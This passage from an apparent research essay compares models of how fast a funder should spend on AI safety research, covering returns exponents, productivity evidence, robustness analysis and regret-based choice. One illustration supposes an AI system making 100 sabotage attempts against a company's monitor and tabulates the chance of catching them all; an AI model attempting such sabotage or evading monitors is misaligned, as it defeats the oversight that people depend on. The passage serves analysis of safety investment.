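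Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that a large donor should give 30% to 50% of the budget by the end of 2029, compared with MacAskill's estimate of 5%. Part of the argument is that other people's donations will grow faster than AI investments. Cook and Corlouer's model can't settle this dispute because it has no separate term for outside research. They reasoned that a funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if there is a lot. This reasoning doesn't cover the amounts in between. In the reference example, 150 units of existing outside research cut the first purchase from 60 to zero.

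The model also keeps returns constant over time, even though its authors thought grantmakers in 2022 were short of good projects and of staff to vet them. They suggested letting the exponents vary by year, which would require users to guess even more values.

### Dickens's two models

Dickens's earlier model has only six inputs. The funder decides once per decade how much to spend, and both AGI's arrival date and the amount of research required follow log-normal distributions. The value is the logarithm of the remaining money if AGI arrives safely and zero otherwise.

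With a median date of 2050, the best plan peaks at about 30% of capital per decade, which Dickens also expresses as 3% a year. By the same conversion, the 5% a year for a ten-year median is about half the fund in one decade, which is much closer to the reference funder's plan than the yearly figure suggests. A model with ten-year steps can't show whether the money should be spent in the first month or the ninth year.

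The logarithm contains a hidden assumption about how much safety is worth. If a fund of 100 survives, giving up a tenth of it lowers the value of a safe outcome by 2.3%. If the same fund is counted as 100 million smaller units, the reduction is only 0.6%. As in Trammell's example, a choice that looks like bookkeeping changes the model's advice, here on safety spending, because the unit determines how little money would be as bad as extinction.

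In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), a donor who knew when AI would arrive would give an equal amount every year until then. If arrival in five years and in ten years are equally likely, the donor splits the money equally between the two plans, giving 15% of starting wealth a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the arrival time follows a log-normal or Pareto distribution with a median of seven years, the donor gives about 20% of starting wealth a year at first, then less over time.

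In this model, Dickens assumes a preference for equal yearly gifts as a compromise between early gifts, which can compound, and later ones, which can draw on better information. Under the reference hazard of 6% a year, his rule allocates 20 to the first year, compared with 62 under the plan that maximises success.

Dickens left out investment returns because a 5% return would barely change the result. The reference example supports this for short timelines, since with a seven-year median the hazard is 9.9% a year and the funder spends everything at once at any lower return. But one commenter expected AI-focused funds to return 50% or more a year, and at 50% the first purchase is only 20. Dickens doubted that such returns would continue.

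### How much accurate timelines are worth

Cook later used the 2022 model to ask how much funders would gain from better forecasts. He compared short timelines (median 2027) with medium timelines (median 2039). For each pair of beliefs, he calculated the benefit of switching from the schedule that suits the old belief to the one that suits the new.

His summary gives a 40% gain in utility for a funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and 20% for the opposite move. In his worked example, the opposite move has the larger gain. Switching to the right schedule raises utility by 20% (from 0.178 to 0.213) when short timelines are correct, and by 35% (from 0.127 to 0.172) when medium timelines are correct. He also writes in his discussion that the largest gains come from correcting a mistaken confidence in short timelines, so the figures in the summary are probably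 swapped.

Changing the probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points brought almost no benefit. If the equations are right, a funder who gives both timelines similar odds can therefore stop refining the forecast fairly early, but the exercise does not estimate the value of checking the equations.

### What a Monte Carlo simulation leaves out

In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws nearly all inputs at random from plausible ranges, and used it to search for a policy that does well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% of capital a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that he had used few samples.

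The simulation addresses the objection that the inputs were guesses, and it is good evidence that the case for spending more than 3% didn't depend on one favorable set of inputs. But Cook used the same equations throughout. More samples would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't help determine whether an S-curve or a power function of spending was the right choice.

In the flow version of the reference example, logarithmic returns remove the interest rate from the answer. A simulation that drew a thousand interest rates between 3% and 15% would therefore return 6% every time, which would make the result look more robust than it is. If returns diminish faster, with θ = 2, the same draws give answers from 4.5% to 10.5%.

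Drawing θ at random as well would fix that problem, because a power law includes the logarithm as a special case. Cook and Corlouer's model has several parameters that, like θ, change the functional form. Moving ρ from 1 to −10 changes preparedness from a weighted average to something close to a minimum. In their tests, nearly all the spending went to research when ρ was 1, but fast early spending on influence was required when ρ was −10. Varying the parameters of a 40-parameter model therefore tests some changes of form.

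The simulation can't test functional forms that none of its parameters can produce. One commenter suspected that very fast spending would do harm, for instance by giving the movement a reputation for waste, but in the model extra spending always buys more research, whatever positive exponent the simulation draws. No draw can make the funder's influence delay AGI, or make a piece of research take 25 years.

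## Measurements of how research output responds to effort

Evidence for one equation over another has to come from outside the models. Economists and historians of science have studied how research output grew with effort in several fields, and a few teams have recently measured research done by AI systems. Some of this work estimates the returns exponent θ or the parallelisation exponent p.

### Steady output from growing budgets

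Cotton-Barratt's theoretical case for logarithmic returns can be checked against history. If a field's resources grow exponentially, each doubling takes the same number of years. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling adds the same amount of output, so total output should rise in a straight line over time.

Cotton-Barratt found this pattern in US drug approvals, which have accumulated at a roughly steady rate although resources for drug research have grown exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Rescher inferred a logarithmic relationship from the data, whereas Cotton-Barratt started from theory and found Rescher's work afterwards.

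Manufacturing gives less direct evidence. Each time the cumulative production of a good doubles, its unit cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. This pattern is evidence of logarithmic returns only if learning effort is proportional to production and the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Cotton-Barratt found both assumptions plausible.

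A straight line is evidence against values of θ far from 1, but it may not rule out values near 1. Suppose a field's resources grow at 5% a year for 40 years and research is perfectly parallel. If θ is 1, the number of discoveries a year stays constant. If θ is 0.5, it rises 2.7-fold, and if θ is 1.5, it falls by 63%. Changes that large would be hard to miss, but noisy yearly counts might hide the 49% rise at θ = 0.8 or the 33% fall at θ = 1.2. If safety research behaved like these fields, its θ would probably lie near the range 0.8 to 1.2. The reference funder should then spend between 50 and 67 at once, a fairly narrow range given how much funders disagree on this question.

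Output can also stay steady because extra money hardly speeds up research. If p is 0.1, then even with θ = 0.5 the number of discoveries a year rises by just 11% over the 40 years. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether the loss of easy discoveries fully explains the record of drug research.

AI safety is also a young field. The square-root returns reported for young fields, which are based on Roland Wagner-Döbler's counts of first-rate contributors, would make the first purchase only 20.

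### Productivity, patents and a chess program

Economists usually estimate the effects of current effort and past discoveries together. They use the equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where p is the exponent on research effort and a higher β means that progress becomes harder more quickly as technology advances. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues applied it to US productivity and estimated β at about 3.1, assuming p = 1.

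*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the same data without fixing p. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. The best fit had p = 1.33 and β = 5.4, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Productivity and effort rose so closely together (their correlation was 0.974) that the 67 years of data separate the two exponents only about as well as three independent observations would.

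The data are only weak evidence that research effort affects productivity. If it had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in eight. Erdil and his co-authors concluded that anyone who believes more researchers drove US productivity growth must believe it for other reasons.

Chess provides better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests a day and output by the program's efficiency, meaning how little computing power it needs to play at a given strength. They could estimate both exponents because they had 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024, and effort rose and fell over that period instead of growing smoothly. They found p = 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. If effort had no effect, chance would produce such a result about one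 time in 250. The estimate could still be biased, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas.

For a funder who knows that AI will arrive in 20 years, p = 0.39 means spending 34% of the initial fund in the first ten years. Moving p by two standard errors in either direction changes this to 23% or 42%. θ has no effect when the arrival date is known, so this is one of the few cases where a measurement leads directly to a spending schedule.

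The equation implies that technology grows with accumulated effort to the power 1/β, so θ = 1 − 1/β if the value of a technology is proportional to its level. The next table includes four other software fields. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of these, so they relied heavily on prior assumptions. The ranges for these four fields are 90% intervals.

| Field | p | β | Implied θ |
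|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, Bloom and colleagues | 1 (assumed) | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| US productivity, Erdil and colleagues | 1.3 (standard error 0.8) | 5.4 (standard error 2.5) | 0.8 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 (standard error 0.08) | 0.48 (standard error 0.07) | −1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 0.99 (0.2 to 4.1) | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.02 (0.2 to 3.9) | 0.0 |
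| Solvers for logic problems | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 0.65 (0.1 to 2.9) | −0.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.29 (0.3 to 5.0) | 0.2 |

The last column depends on how one scales output. A negative θ means increasing returns, and a safety funder with such returns would save everything. On these figures, software research looks unlike the logarithmic fields that Cotton-Barratt described, but a different scale can change that result. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and Erdil and colleagues counted every 99 extra points as a doubling of Stockfish's efficiency. In their fit, each doubling of accumulated effort multiplies efficiency by 4.3, which looks like strongly increasing returns. The same doubling adds about 208 Elo points every time, which is the logarithmic pattern, with θ = 1.

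Both scales are valid: someone paying for computing power cares about efficiency, while someone who wants to win games cares more about Elo. The parallelisation exponent has the advantage of being 0.39 on both scales, because it describes how effort adds to the stock, not what the stock is worth.

Other estimates of p are mostly low. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates older studies, several of which measure output in patents. The exponents on research effort in the table range from 0.10 to 0.85, and nearly all are below 0.5. With the known date, an exponent below 0.5 means spending at least 27% of the initial fund in the first ten years. Erdil and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses that found fairly strong diminishing returns to current effort and weaker ones to the stock of ideas. A change in patent law can alter patent counts without any change in research.

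Repeating this exercise for AI safety would first require deciding whose effort to count. Suppose the number of people in dedicated safety organisations grew at 30% a year, and the total number of researchers whose work bears on safety at 10%. If useful output also grew at 10%, the ratio of output growth to input growth would be a third on the narrow count and 1 on the broad one. Erdil and colleagues warn that this difference is largest in new fields, where a narrow count starts from a low base and grows quickly.

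### How efficiently AI systems experiment

Measuring p should be easier when the researchers are AIs, because an experimenter can copy them. Someone could give the same project to 10, 20 and 40 copies of a model and compare the results. No one seems to have published such a measurement.

Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, cautions that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

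Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently a model uses experiments. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. The eight tasks are open-ended problems from AI development, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

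The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Roughly speaking, it needed 17 hours of computing to match what the expert did in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, so the gain may be smaller in research that lacks them.

Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so the result measures a gain in speed and does not estimate p. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that serial and parallel computing are not interchangeable. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more processors only allow more experiments in each round. In a timing model, better experimental judgment would therefore shorten serial work.

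The rate of improvement depends greatly on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, a rate of 16-fold a year. Their final scores, which don't account for how much computing they used, have doubled every 14.6 months, a rate of less than twofold a year.

Before December 2025, efficiency had also doubled about every 14 months. If a gain in efficiency works like extra computing, doubling the computing once doubled the score but now raises it by only about 15%. That would move θ from roughly 0 to 0.8, so a power law fitted to the earlier years would have overestimated the later gains. I don't put much weight on these two values of θ, because Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a change in the tasks, the computing budget or the human standard could alter the doubling time.

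The same measurements affect forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, its median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend continues.

### AI agents on alignment problems and in mathematics

The closest thing to a measurement of parallel safety research is Wen and colleagues' trial, in which nine agents raised a score from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a total of 800 agent-hours, at about $22 per agent-hour, and plots the agents' progress against cumulative hours. Such a plot does not distinguish one agent working for 800 hours from nine working for about 89 hours each. Estimating p would require repeating the trial with different numbers of agents.

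The measured benefit of those hours also varied widely between tests. The 0.97 was on a set of chat data. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics data and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. On one of Anthropic's production models, according to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, the gain was half a point and not statistically significant. A modeller could therefore use this trial to justify assuming that 800 hours of research achieves anything from almost nothing to almost complete success.

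Unlike that problem, much safety research has no score, so people have to judge whether an experiment is worth running. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment with a benchmark called TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal. In each of its 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, a model has to predict which proposal experienced researchers preferred. Other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so this result is weak evidence of any skill. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect test, because the experts may be wrong about which experiments would work.

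Mathematics is an example of what parallel effort can do when such judgment matters less. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

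If OpenAI had given the model a random half of the problems, the expected number of successes would have been about 186. Output was therefore proportional to effort, which looks like p = 1, but this follows from the set-up, because work on one problem didn't have to wait for work on another. The run gives little information about what more effort on the same problems would achieve, because a single pass through the list fits very different assumptions about repeated attempts. Ten attempts at each problem would solve 62% of them if every new attempt had the same 9% chance of success, but only 9% if the model could solve 9% of the problems and had no chance with the rest.

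Safety research also differs from this list of problems in ways that make the 9% figure hard to apply to it. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, whereas a large part of safety research is finding out what the problem is. Mathematicians can also check a proof, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, but a mistaken argument that an AI system is safe might go unnoticed until people relied on it. Each solved problem in mathematics is valuable even if the others stay open, but a developer who has dealt with 9% of the ways a system could cause a catastrophe may have made it only slightly safer.

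### The curves funders assume

Without measurements, funders have to assume a curve. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used a power law to plan how it would divide its money among causes in 2022. For the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, it set θ at 0.375 in 2021, so that doubling the money lowers the marginal value by 23%. It estimated θ by fitting curves to GiveWell's projections, which GiveWell was quite uncertain about.

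The exponent is low partly because these charities can work in many places. When a funder has paid for the best opportunities in one region, it can move to another that is nearly as good. For research and advocacy, which depend more on finding the right people, Open Philanthropy expected returns to be closer to logarithmic. It later described logarithmic returns as its default assumption for grantmaking.

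The choice affects how a funder should react to becoming richer. Suppose the funder now accepts grants that are 10% less cost-effective than before. Its spending rises by 32% if θ = 0.375, but by only 11% if returns are logarithmic. Open Philanthropy accordingly expected its support for GiveWell's charities to change by a larger percentage than its assets, and its support for areas with faster diminishing returns to change less.

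A safety funder has reason to be careful about adopting the lower exponent. In the reference example, θ = 0.375 is just under the limit of 0.4, so no best schedule exists, whereas with a logarithm the best schedule is to spend 60 at once. Open Philanthropy avoided this problem in its planning because its main donors want to give away their money within their lifetimes and it expected good opportunities in global health to become scarcer. The recommended spending rate in its model was about 9% of assets a year for charities like GiveWell's.

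### Similar curves with different advice

Even good data on safety research might not be enough to choose a curve. Suppose researchers knew that the chance of success was 20% when the research stock was 100 and 40% when it was 400. Whatever the returns exponent, some curve passes through both points.

| Returns exponent θ | Success at a stock of 100 | At 200 | At 400 | At 1,600 | First purchase in the reference example |
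|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 28% | 40% | 80% | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 60 |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 40% | 45% | 80 |

Between the two known points, the curves never differ by much more than five percentage points. At four times the largest observed stock, they differ by 35 percentage points, and they imply very different plans for a funder from the start. A funder who plans to let a fund compound for decades, or to buy a huge amount of AI labour late, is relying on a part of the curve with no data.

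No such percentages exist for catastrophic risk. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers cannot count how many fewer happen when people do more safety work. They can measure the number of papers, benchmark scores or the number of failures a method fixes. Gan had to infer the productivity of safety research from forecasters' judgments about how much a pause would help. A measurable score would be a good substitute if risk fell in proportion to gains in the score, but in some plausible cases it doesn't.

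Suppose a company uses a monitor to catch an AI system's sabotage attempts, and each doubling of research halves the share of attempts the monitor misses. Suppose also that the system makes 100 independent attempts and that a single missed attempt would cause a disaster.

| Research stock | Share of attempts caught | Chance of catching all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.6% |
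| 4 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 28% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 53% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 73% |

The share of attempts caught has steeply diminishing returns, with θ = 2. A funder who fitted a curve to this measure would conclude that most of the benefit comes from the first few units and spend 80 of the 100 immediately. The chance of catching every attempt follows an S-curve. The first doubling adds less than one percentage point, and the fourth adds 25. A funder with little money might then do better to save until it could pay for the later doublings.

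## Testing whether a conclusion comes from the form

When several curves fit the same data but lead to different advice, a critic can object that a timing model only restates its assumptions. The finance economist Paul Pfleiderer makes this objection to models in his own field in *Camaleones* (2014), the Spanish version of his essay "Chameleons". He argues that a theorist can, deliberately or not, start with a result, work backwards to assumptions that produce it, and defend them as simplifications that keep the mathematics manageable. He compares this to cherry-picking data.

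In the reference example, an adviser can easily choose assumptions that give the answer they want. Suppose they want the funder to spend 35 at once. With interest at 10% and a hazard of 6%, a returns exponent of 0.62 gives that answer, and so does a decay rate of 7% with logarithmic returns. Both the exponent and the decay rate are within the ranges people find plausible. An adviser who wants the funder to save everything can assume a known date.

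Pfleiderer does not object to models that only explore what follows from a set of assumptions, which he calls bookshelf models. A model becomes a chameleon when people use it to recommend a policy but call it a theoretical exercise when someone questions its assumptions. The process often starts with a careless citation. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Pfleiderer describes how people shorten "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions" to "Q shows that X", and how some readers then take X as a plausible claim about the world.

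Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them beforehand. That is reasonable for a model of inflation, but nobody can run the arrival of AI several times and compare spending schedules, so the objection they are answering is stronger for timing models than for most of economics. Someone who assumes a known date and a constant price for research has practically assumed that the funder should wait, and later observations are unlikely to correct the mistake in time.

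Without such tests, people have to check the assumptions against what they already know. Pfleiderer accepts that they will disagree, but he doesn't think this makes all models equally credible. His example is a model in which the height of male actors determines US inflation, which no economist would take seriously even before seeing data. In a comment quoted by himaginary (2014) in *カメレオン*, the economist Paul Krugman adds that an assumption only has to be realistic enough for its purpose. A constant hazard may be realistic enough to show that funders shouldn't save everything, but too crude to settle whether they should spend 40 or 60.

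### What a deduction can add

People don't see all the consequences of what they assume, even though a valid deduction contains nothing beyond its premises. Few would guess that logarithmic returns make the interest rate irrelevant to a funder who pays for a flow of safety work. Cook and Corlouer wrote their own equations and were still surprised that the equations implied faster spending when research is highly serial.

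Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, describe modelling as a kind of extended cognition, in which people use equations to infer conclusions from assumptions. On this view, a model, like long division, can change someone's mind by showing what follows from their assumptions. It's useful if they are more confident in the assumptions than in the conclusion. If they are less confident in the assumptions, a surprising result is a reason to re-examine them.

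Working backwards from a result can also be honest. Pfleiderer praises Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, who in 1958 set out what must be true for a company's mix of debt and shares not to affect its value. Economists could then ask which of those conditions fail in practice. A timing model can likewise show what a funder has to believe for saving to be right.

### When models agree

If a conclusion follows from several different models, it seems less likely to come from a quirk of any one of them. The biologist Richard Levins made this argument in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call comparing models in this way robustness analysis.

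Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, explain what robustness analysis can do by distinguishing substantial assumptions from tractability assumptions. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that the modeller thinks are at work, while tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable. If the result stays the same when the modeller swaps one tractability assumption for another, it probably comes from the substantial ones.

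One example is Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. It assumes that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so that it doesn't have to model a transport industry. Later economists replaced this assumption with linear transport costs, also changed the description of consumers' tastes, and got the same main results. But when they added a cost for transporting farm goods, the results changed. Economists took this as a discovery about farm transport, because that cost is real and the first model had left it out.

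Failures of robustness in timing models also come in these two kinds. Many modellers choose a logarithm because it is easy to solve, so it's a bad sign if replacing it with a nearby power law changes the advice. A change in advice is more informative when it comes from treating safety work as a flow instead of a lasting stock, since some safety work lasts and some does not.

The standard objection is that comparing models can't test an assumption they all share. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that models may agree only because of something they have in common. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that whole models don't have to be independent, as long as the modeller has no reason to think that one tractability assumption causes the same error as its replacement. They concede that this can go wrong, citing a case from biology in which many models gave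 the result that natural selection between groups has no effect. According to the philosopher William Wimsatt, those models all contained the same hidden bias.

Harris (2021) rejects the reply in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, arguing that models' results can't have the probabilistic independence the reply needs, and that even a revised version of the argument fails in most if not all cases. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) had earlier defended their account in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* against two other critics who thought models were rarely independent in the required way.

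Suppose five models choose between two recommendations. There is a 30% chance that an assumption they all share is false, in which case all five give the same wrong advice. If the assumption is true, each model independently has an 80% chance of being right. A single model is then right with probability 56%. If all five agree, the probability that they are right is only 43%, because they always agree when the assumption is false but often disagree when it is true. If the chance that the shared assumption is false is only 5%, agreement raises the probability of being right from 76% to 86%.

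In Cook and Corlouer's model and in both of Dickens's, safety spending has no effect on when AI arrives. Even if many such models give the same result, a funder can't use them to decide what to do if paying for safety research also speeds up AI.

### A test in four steps

Comparing finished models is difficult because they differ in many ways at once. It's easier to change one thing at a time inside a single model:

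1. Write a family of equations that contains the rival forms as special cases.
2. Ask it a yes-or-no question, and find the point where the answer changes.
3. Compare that point with the range that the evidence allows.
4. See what advice holds over the whole range, including when several things change together.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* provides an example. It asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff. This delay hurts customers more if they can use the compute that capability research releases when the takeoff ends. Under the baseline equations, customers are the better source if they would have more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff. Their share would be between 45% and 95%, depending on demand.

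If customers' compute enters the value of services with an exponent of 0.25 instead of the paper's usual square root, the threshold rises to 240%, which customers' share can't reach, so capability research should be worthwhile whatever the demand. With an exponent of 0.75, the threshold falls to 43%, and serving customers should be worthwhile in every case. The tested changes to the hazard equations only move the threshold between 61.8% and 65.3%. A week of modelling work on this question would therefore be better spent on the value of services than on the hazard equations.

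The conclusion can also depend on the value of an ordinary parameter. If capability research takes more than 64% of the lab's compute at the start, it should pay even when customers could use everything it releases. According to estimates cited in the paper, OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research in 2025, and at least 73% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. The Anthropic figure includes free users and internal use as well as research, so these estimates don't show whether a typical lab is above or below 64%.

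Some answers change little when a model's assumptions change. In Gan's takeoff model, the date after which a pause does harm moves from month 15.9 to month 16.7 if the lab puts its capability compute into safety research during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its compute to customers.

### The reference example under the test

The table collects results from the earlier derivations, with one change to the reference example in each row.

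| Version | Spent at the start |
|---|---|
| Base case: hazard of 6%, logarithmic returns, lasting research | 60 |
| Square-root returns (θ = 0.5) | 20 |
| Faster diminishing returns (θ = 2) | 80 |
| Protection as a flow | Nothing at once, then 6 a year at first |
| Known arrival date | 0 |
| Hazard of 4% | 40 |
| Hazard of 8% | 80 |

The last two rows change only a parameter. Raising the hazard from 4% to 8% shortens the mean time to AI from 25 years to 12.5 and doubles the first purchase. Well-informed people could easily disagree that much about the timing. If θ is between 0.8 and 1.2, as the record of older fields suggests, the first purchase varies only from 50 to 67. For a funder who accepts that range, the hazard matters more than the shape of returns. The arrival law and the choice between stock and flow can still reduce the first purchase to zero.

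Suppose we are deciding whether to spend more than half the fund on the first day. The logarithm is a special case of a power law, and the answer changes at θ = 0.8. Varying the decay rate of research moves the model between treating research as lasting and treating it as a flow, and the answer changes at 2% a year. That is below Cook and Corlouer's best guess of 3% but within their interval of 1% to 20%. For the hazard, the answer changes at 5%. All three values are plausible, so the example does not firmly support spending more than half at once.

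The advice to spend at least a fifth seems better supported, but it can fail when two assumptions change together. The first purchase is 20 at θ = 0.5 and also 20 at a decay rate of 20%, but it is only about 7 with both changes. Changes can also cancel out. With square-root returns and a hazard of 8%, the funder spends 60, the same as in the base case.

A gamma distribution with shape parameter k connects the constant hazard to a known date. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and as k rises with the mean held at 16.7 years, arrival becomes more concentrated around that date. For any k above 1, the hazard starts at zero, so the purchase at the first instant drops to zero. This drop comes from measuring spending at a single instant. At k = 1.1 the funder still spends 29 during the first day and 55 during the first year, compared with 62 in the first year under the constant hazard.

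First-year spending is a fairer measure, and it falls below half the fund when k is about 1.17. At that k, the chance that AI arrives within three years is 13%, compared with 16% under the constant hazard. The chance is 10% in Ord's forecast, which corresponds to a k of about 1.4 and first-year spending of 36. So a difference of a few percentage points in the chance of very early arrival is enough to change the answer, and forecasters can hardly measure a difference that small.

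### A rule that survives, and an assumption that breaks it

For every value of θ, the reference funder should spend everything at once when the hazard is at least as high as the interest rate. An objection only to the logarithm therefore doesn't undermine this rule.

But every version with a different θ still assumes that the funder can turn any amount of money into research in a day. Trying more values of θ can't test that assumption, as the objection to robustness analysis would predict. If research output is the square root of the rate of spending (p = 0.5), a fund of 100 buys about half a unit of research when spent in one day and 10 units when spread over a year. Even at p = 0.9, it buys 35 units in a day and 63 over a year.

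With p = 0.5, logarithmic returns, and the hazard and interest rate both at 10%, the funder in a numerical solution spends about a third of the fund in the first year and nearly nine tenths within ten years (in today's money). The funder should still hurry, but the rule to spend everything at once no longer holds. That rule also fails if research is useful only above a minimum amount, and if research goes out of date, the rule starts to apply at a higher hazard.

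### A precedent in climate economics

Climate economists faced the same problem when working out how quickly countries should cut emissions. Cuts get cheaper as technology improves, but models can represent the improvement in different ways. *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (Goulder and Mathai, 2000) compares two of them. If technology improves through research, it's best to move some cuts from the present to the future. If it improves as companies learn by making and using cleaner equipment, the effect on timing could go either way, because countries still have a reason to wait for cheaper technology, but early cuts help bring its cost down.

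In their simulations, though, the effect on the timing of cuts was "very weak". The choice of form could change the direction of the advice without changing the schedule much, so a modeller who finds that an answer reverses should also check how much the schedule changes. Other models gave larger effects. Schwoon and Tol report in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change* that detailed energy-system models that include learning by practice suggest much more early abatement.

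Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2024), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, made a more controlled comparison between technology that improves by itself and technology that improves through practice. They put both forms into the same equations for the economy and the climate, and fitted the costs to more than 700 scenarios from existing models. The amount worth paying at the start to avoid one more tonne of carbon dioxide differed by $73 between the two forms. Almost all of that gap was a subsidy for using clean technology early, so that others benefit from what its users learn.

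The effect of the form also depended on the goal. Learning through practice could lower emissions throughout the path when the goal was to balance the costs of cuts against climate damage. When the goal was to meet a fixed temperature limit as cheaply as possible, it led to later cuts, though the effect was weaker than with technology that improves by itself. Coppens and colleagues also reviewed 22 families of models used to advise governments. Technology improves by itself in most of them, and those that include learning through practice often leave out the reason it gives for acting early.

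A safety funder faces a similar choice between functional forms. If a separate investment in tools will make safety research cheaper, the funder should pay for the tools first and save the rest of its money. If researchers become more productive only by doing the research, the price may not fall while the funder waits.

### Choosing without knowing the form

Sometimes the funder has to act before any evidence can show which form is right. The funder can then give each form a probability and choose the plan with the best average result, weighted by those probabilities. Another option is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. A plan's regret under a given form is how much worse its result would be than that of the best plan for that form.

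Suppose that the funder doesn't know whether safety work is a lasting stock or a flow, and that a doubling of protection is worth the same in both cases. All the plans here spend some money immediately and then 6% of the remaining fund each year. The table shows how large a fund the best plan for each form would need to do equally well.

| Spent at once | If the work lasts | If it is a flow |
|---|---|---|
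| 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 30 | 95 | 70 |
| 14 | 86 | 86 |
| 10 | 83 | 90 |
| 0 | 69 | 100 |

If the two models are equally probable, spending about 10 immediately gives the best average result. Spending 30, the average of the recommended 60 and 0, does worse on average than spending 0 immediately. The funder should therefore average each plan's results across the models rather than average the recommended amounts.

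The funder minimises the largest regret by spending 14 at once, which does as well as a fund of 86 in either case. If the funder became 80% confident that the work lasts, the plan with the best average result would move from 10 to about 32, but the plan with the smallest maximum regret would stay at 14. Minimising the largest regret ignores probabilities, which helps when they are little better than guesses but wastes any real evidence the funder has.

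The result of minimising regret also depends heavily on which forms are on the list. If we add a known arrival date of 16.7 years, the plan that spends 14 at once does only as well as a fund of 26, and this new regret is far larger than the others. A funder who thought a known date almost impossible would have to leave it off the list, which informally reintroduces probability.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* applies this method to a regulator who has to fix a lab's compute shares before knowing how safety research works. It considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how much of it carries over to stronger models, whether it needs more compute as the lab grows, whether it also makes AI more capable, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. In the ten where safety research doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule's catastrophe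 risk is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than that of the best rule tested for that case. When safety research does advance capability, the gap is between 7.2 and 10.7 points across the paper's variations.

A regulator can therefore use regret to decide what to find out first. In one case, with a worst regret of 5.9 points, learning whether safety research advances capability would remove the regret entirely, while learning whether the research is weak would not reduce it. All 13 possibilities use the same curve for the returns to safety compute and the same value of services, so the small regrets don't show how well the rule would do if either is wrong. A rule can also have a small regret and still leave a large risk. If danger continues after the takeoff, the same rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, and its regret is low only because the other rules tested are about as bad.
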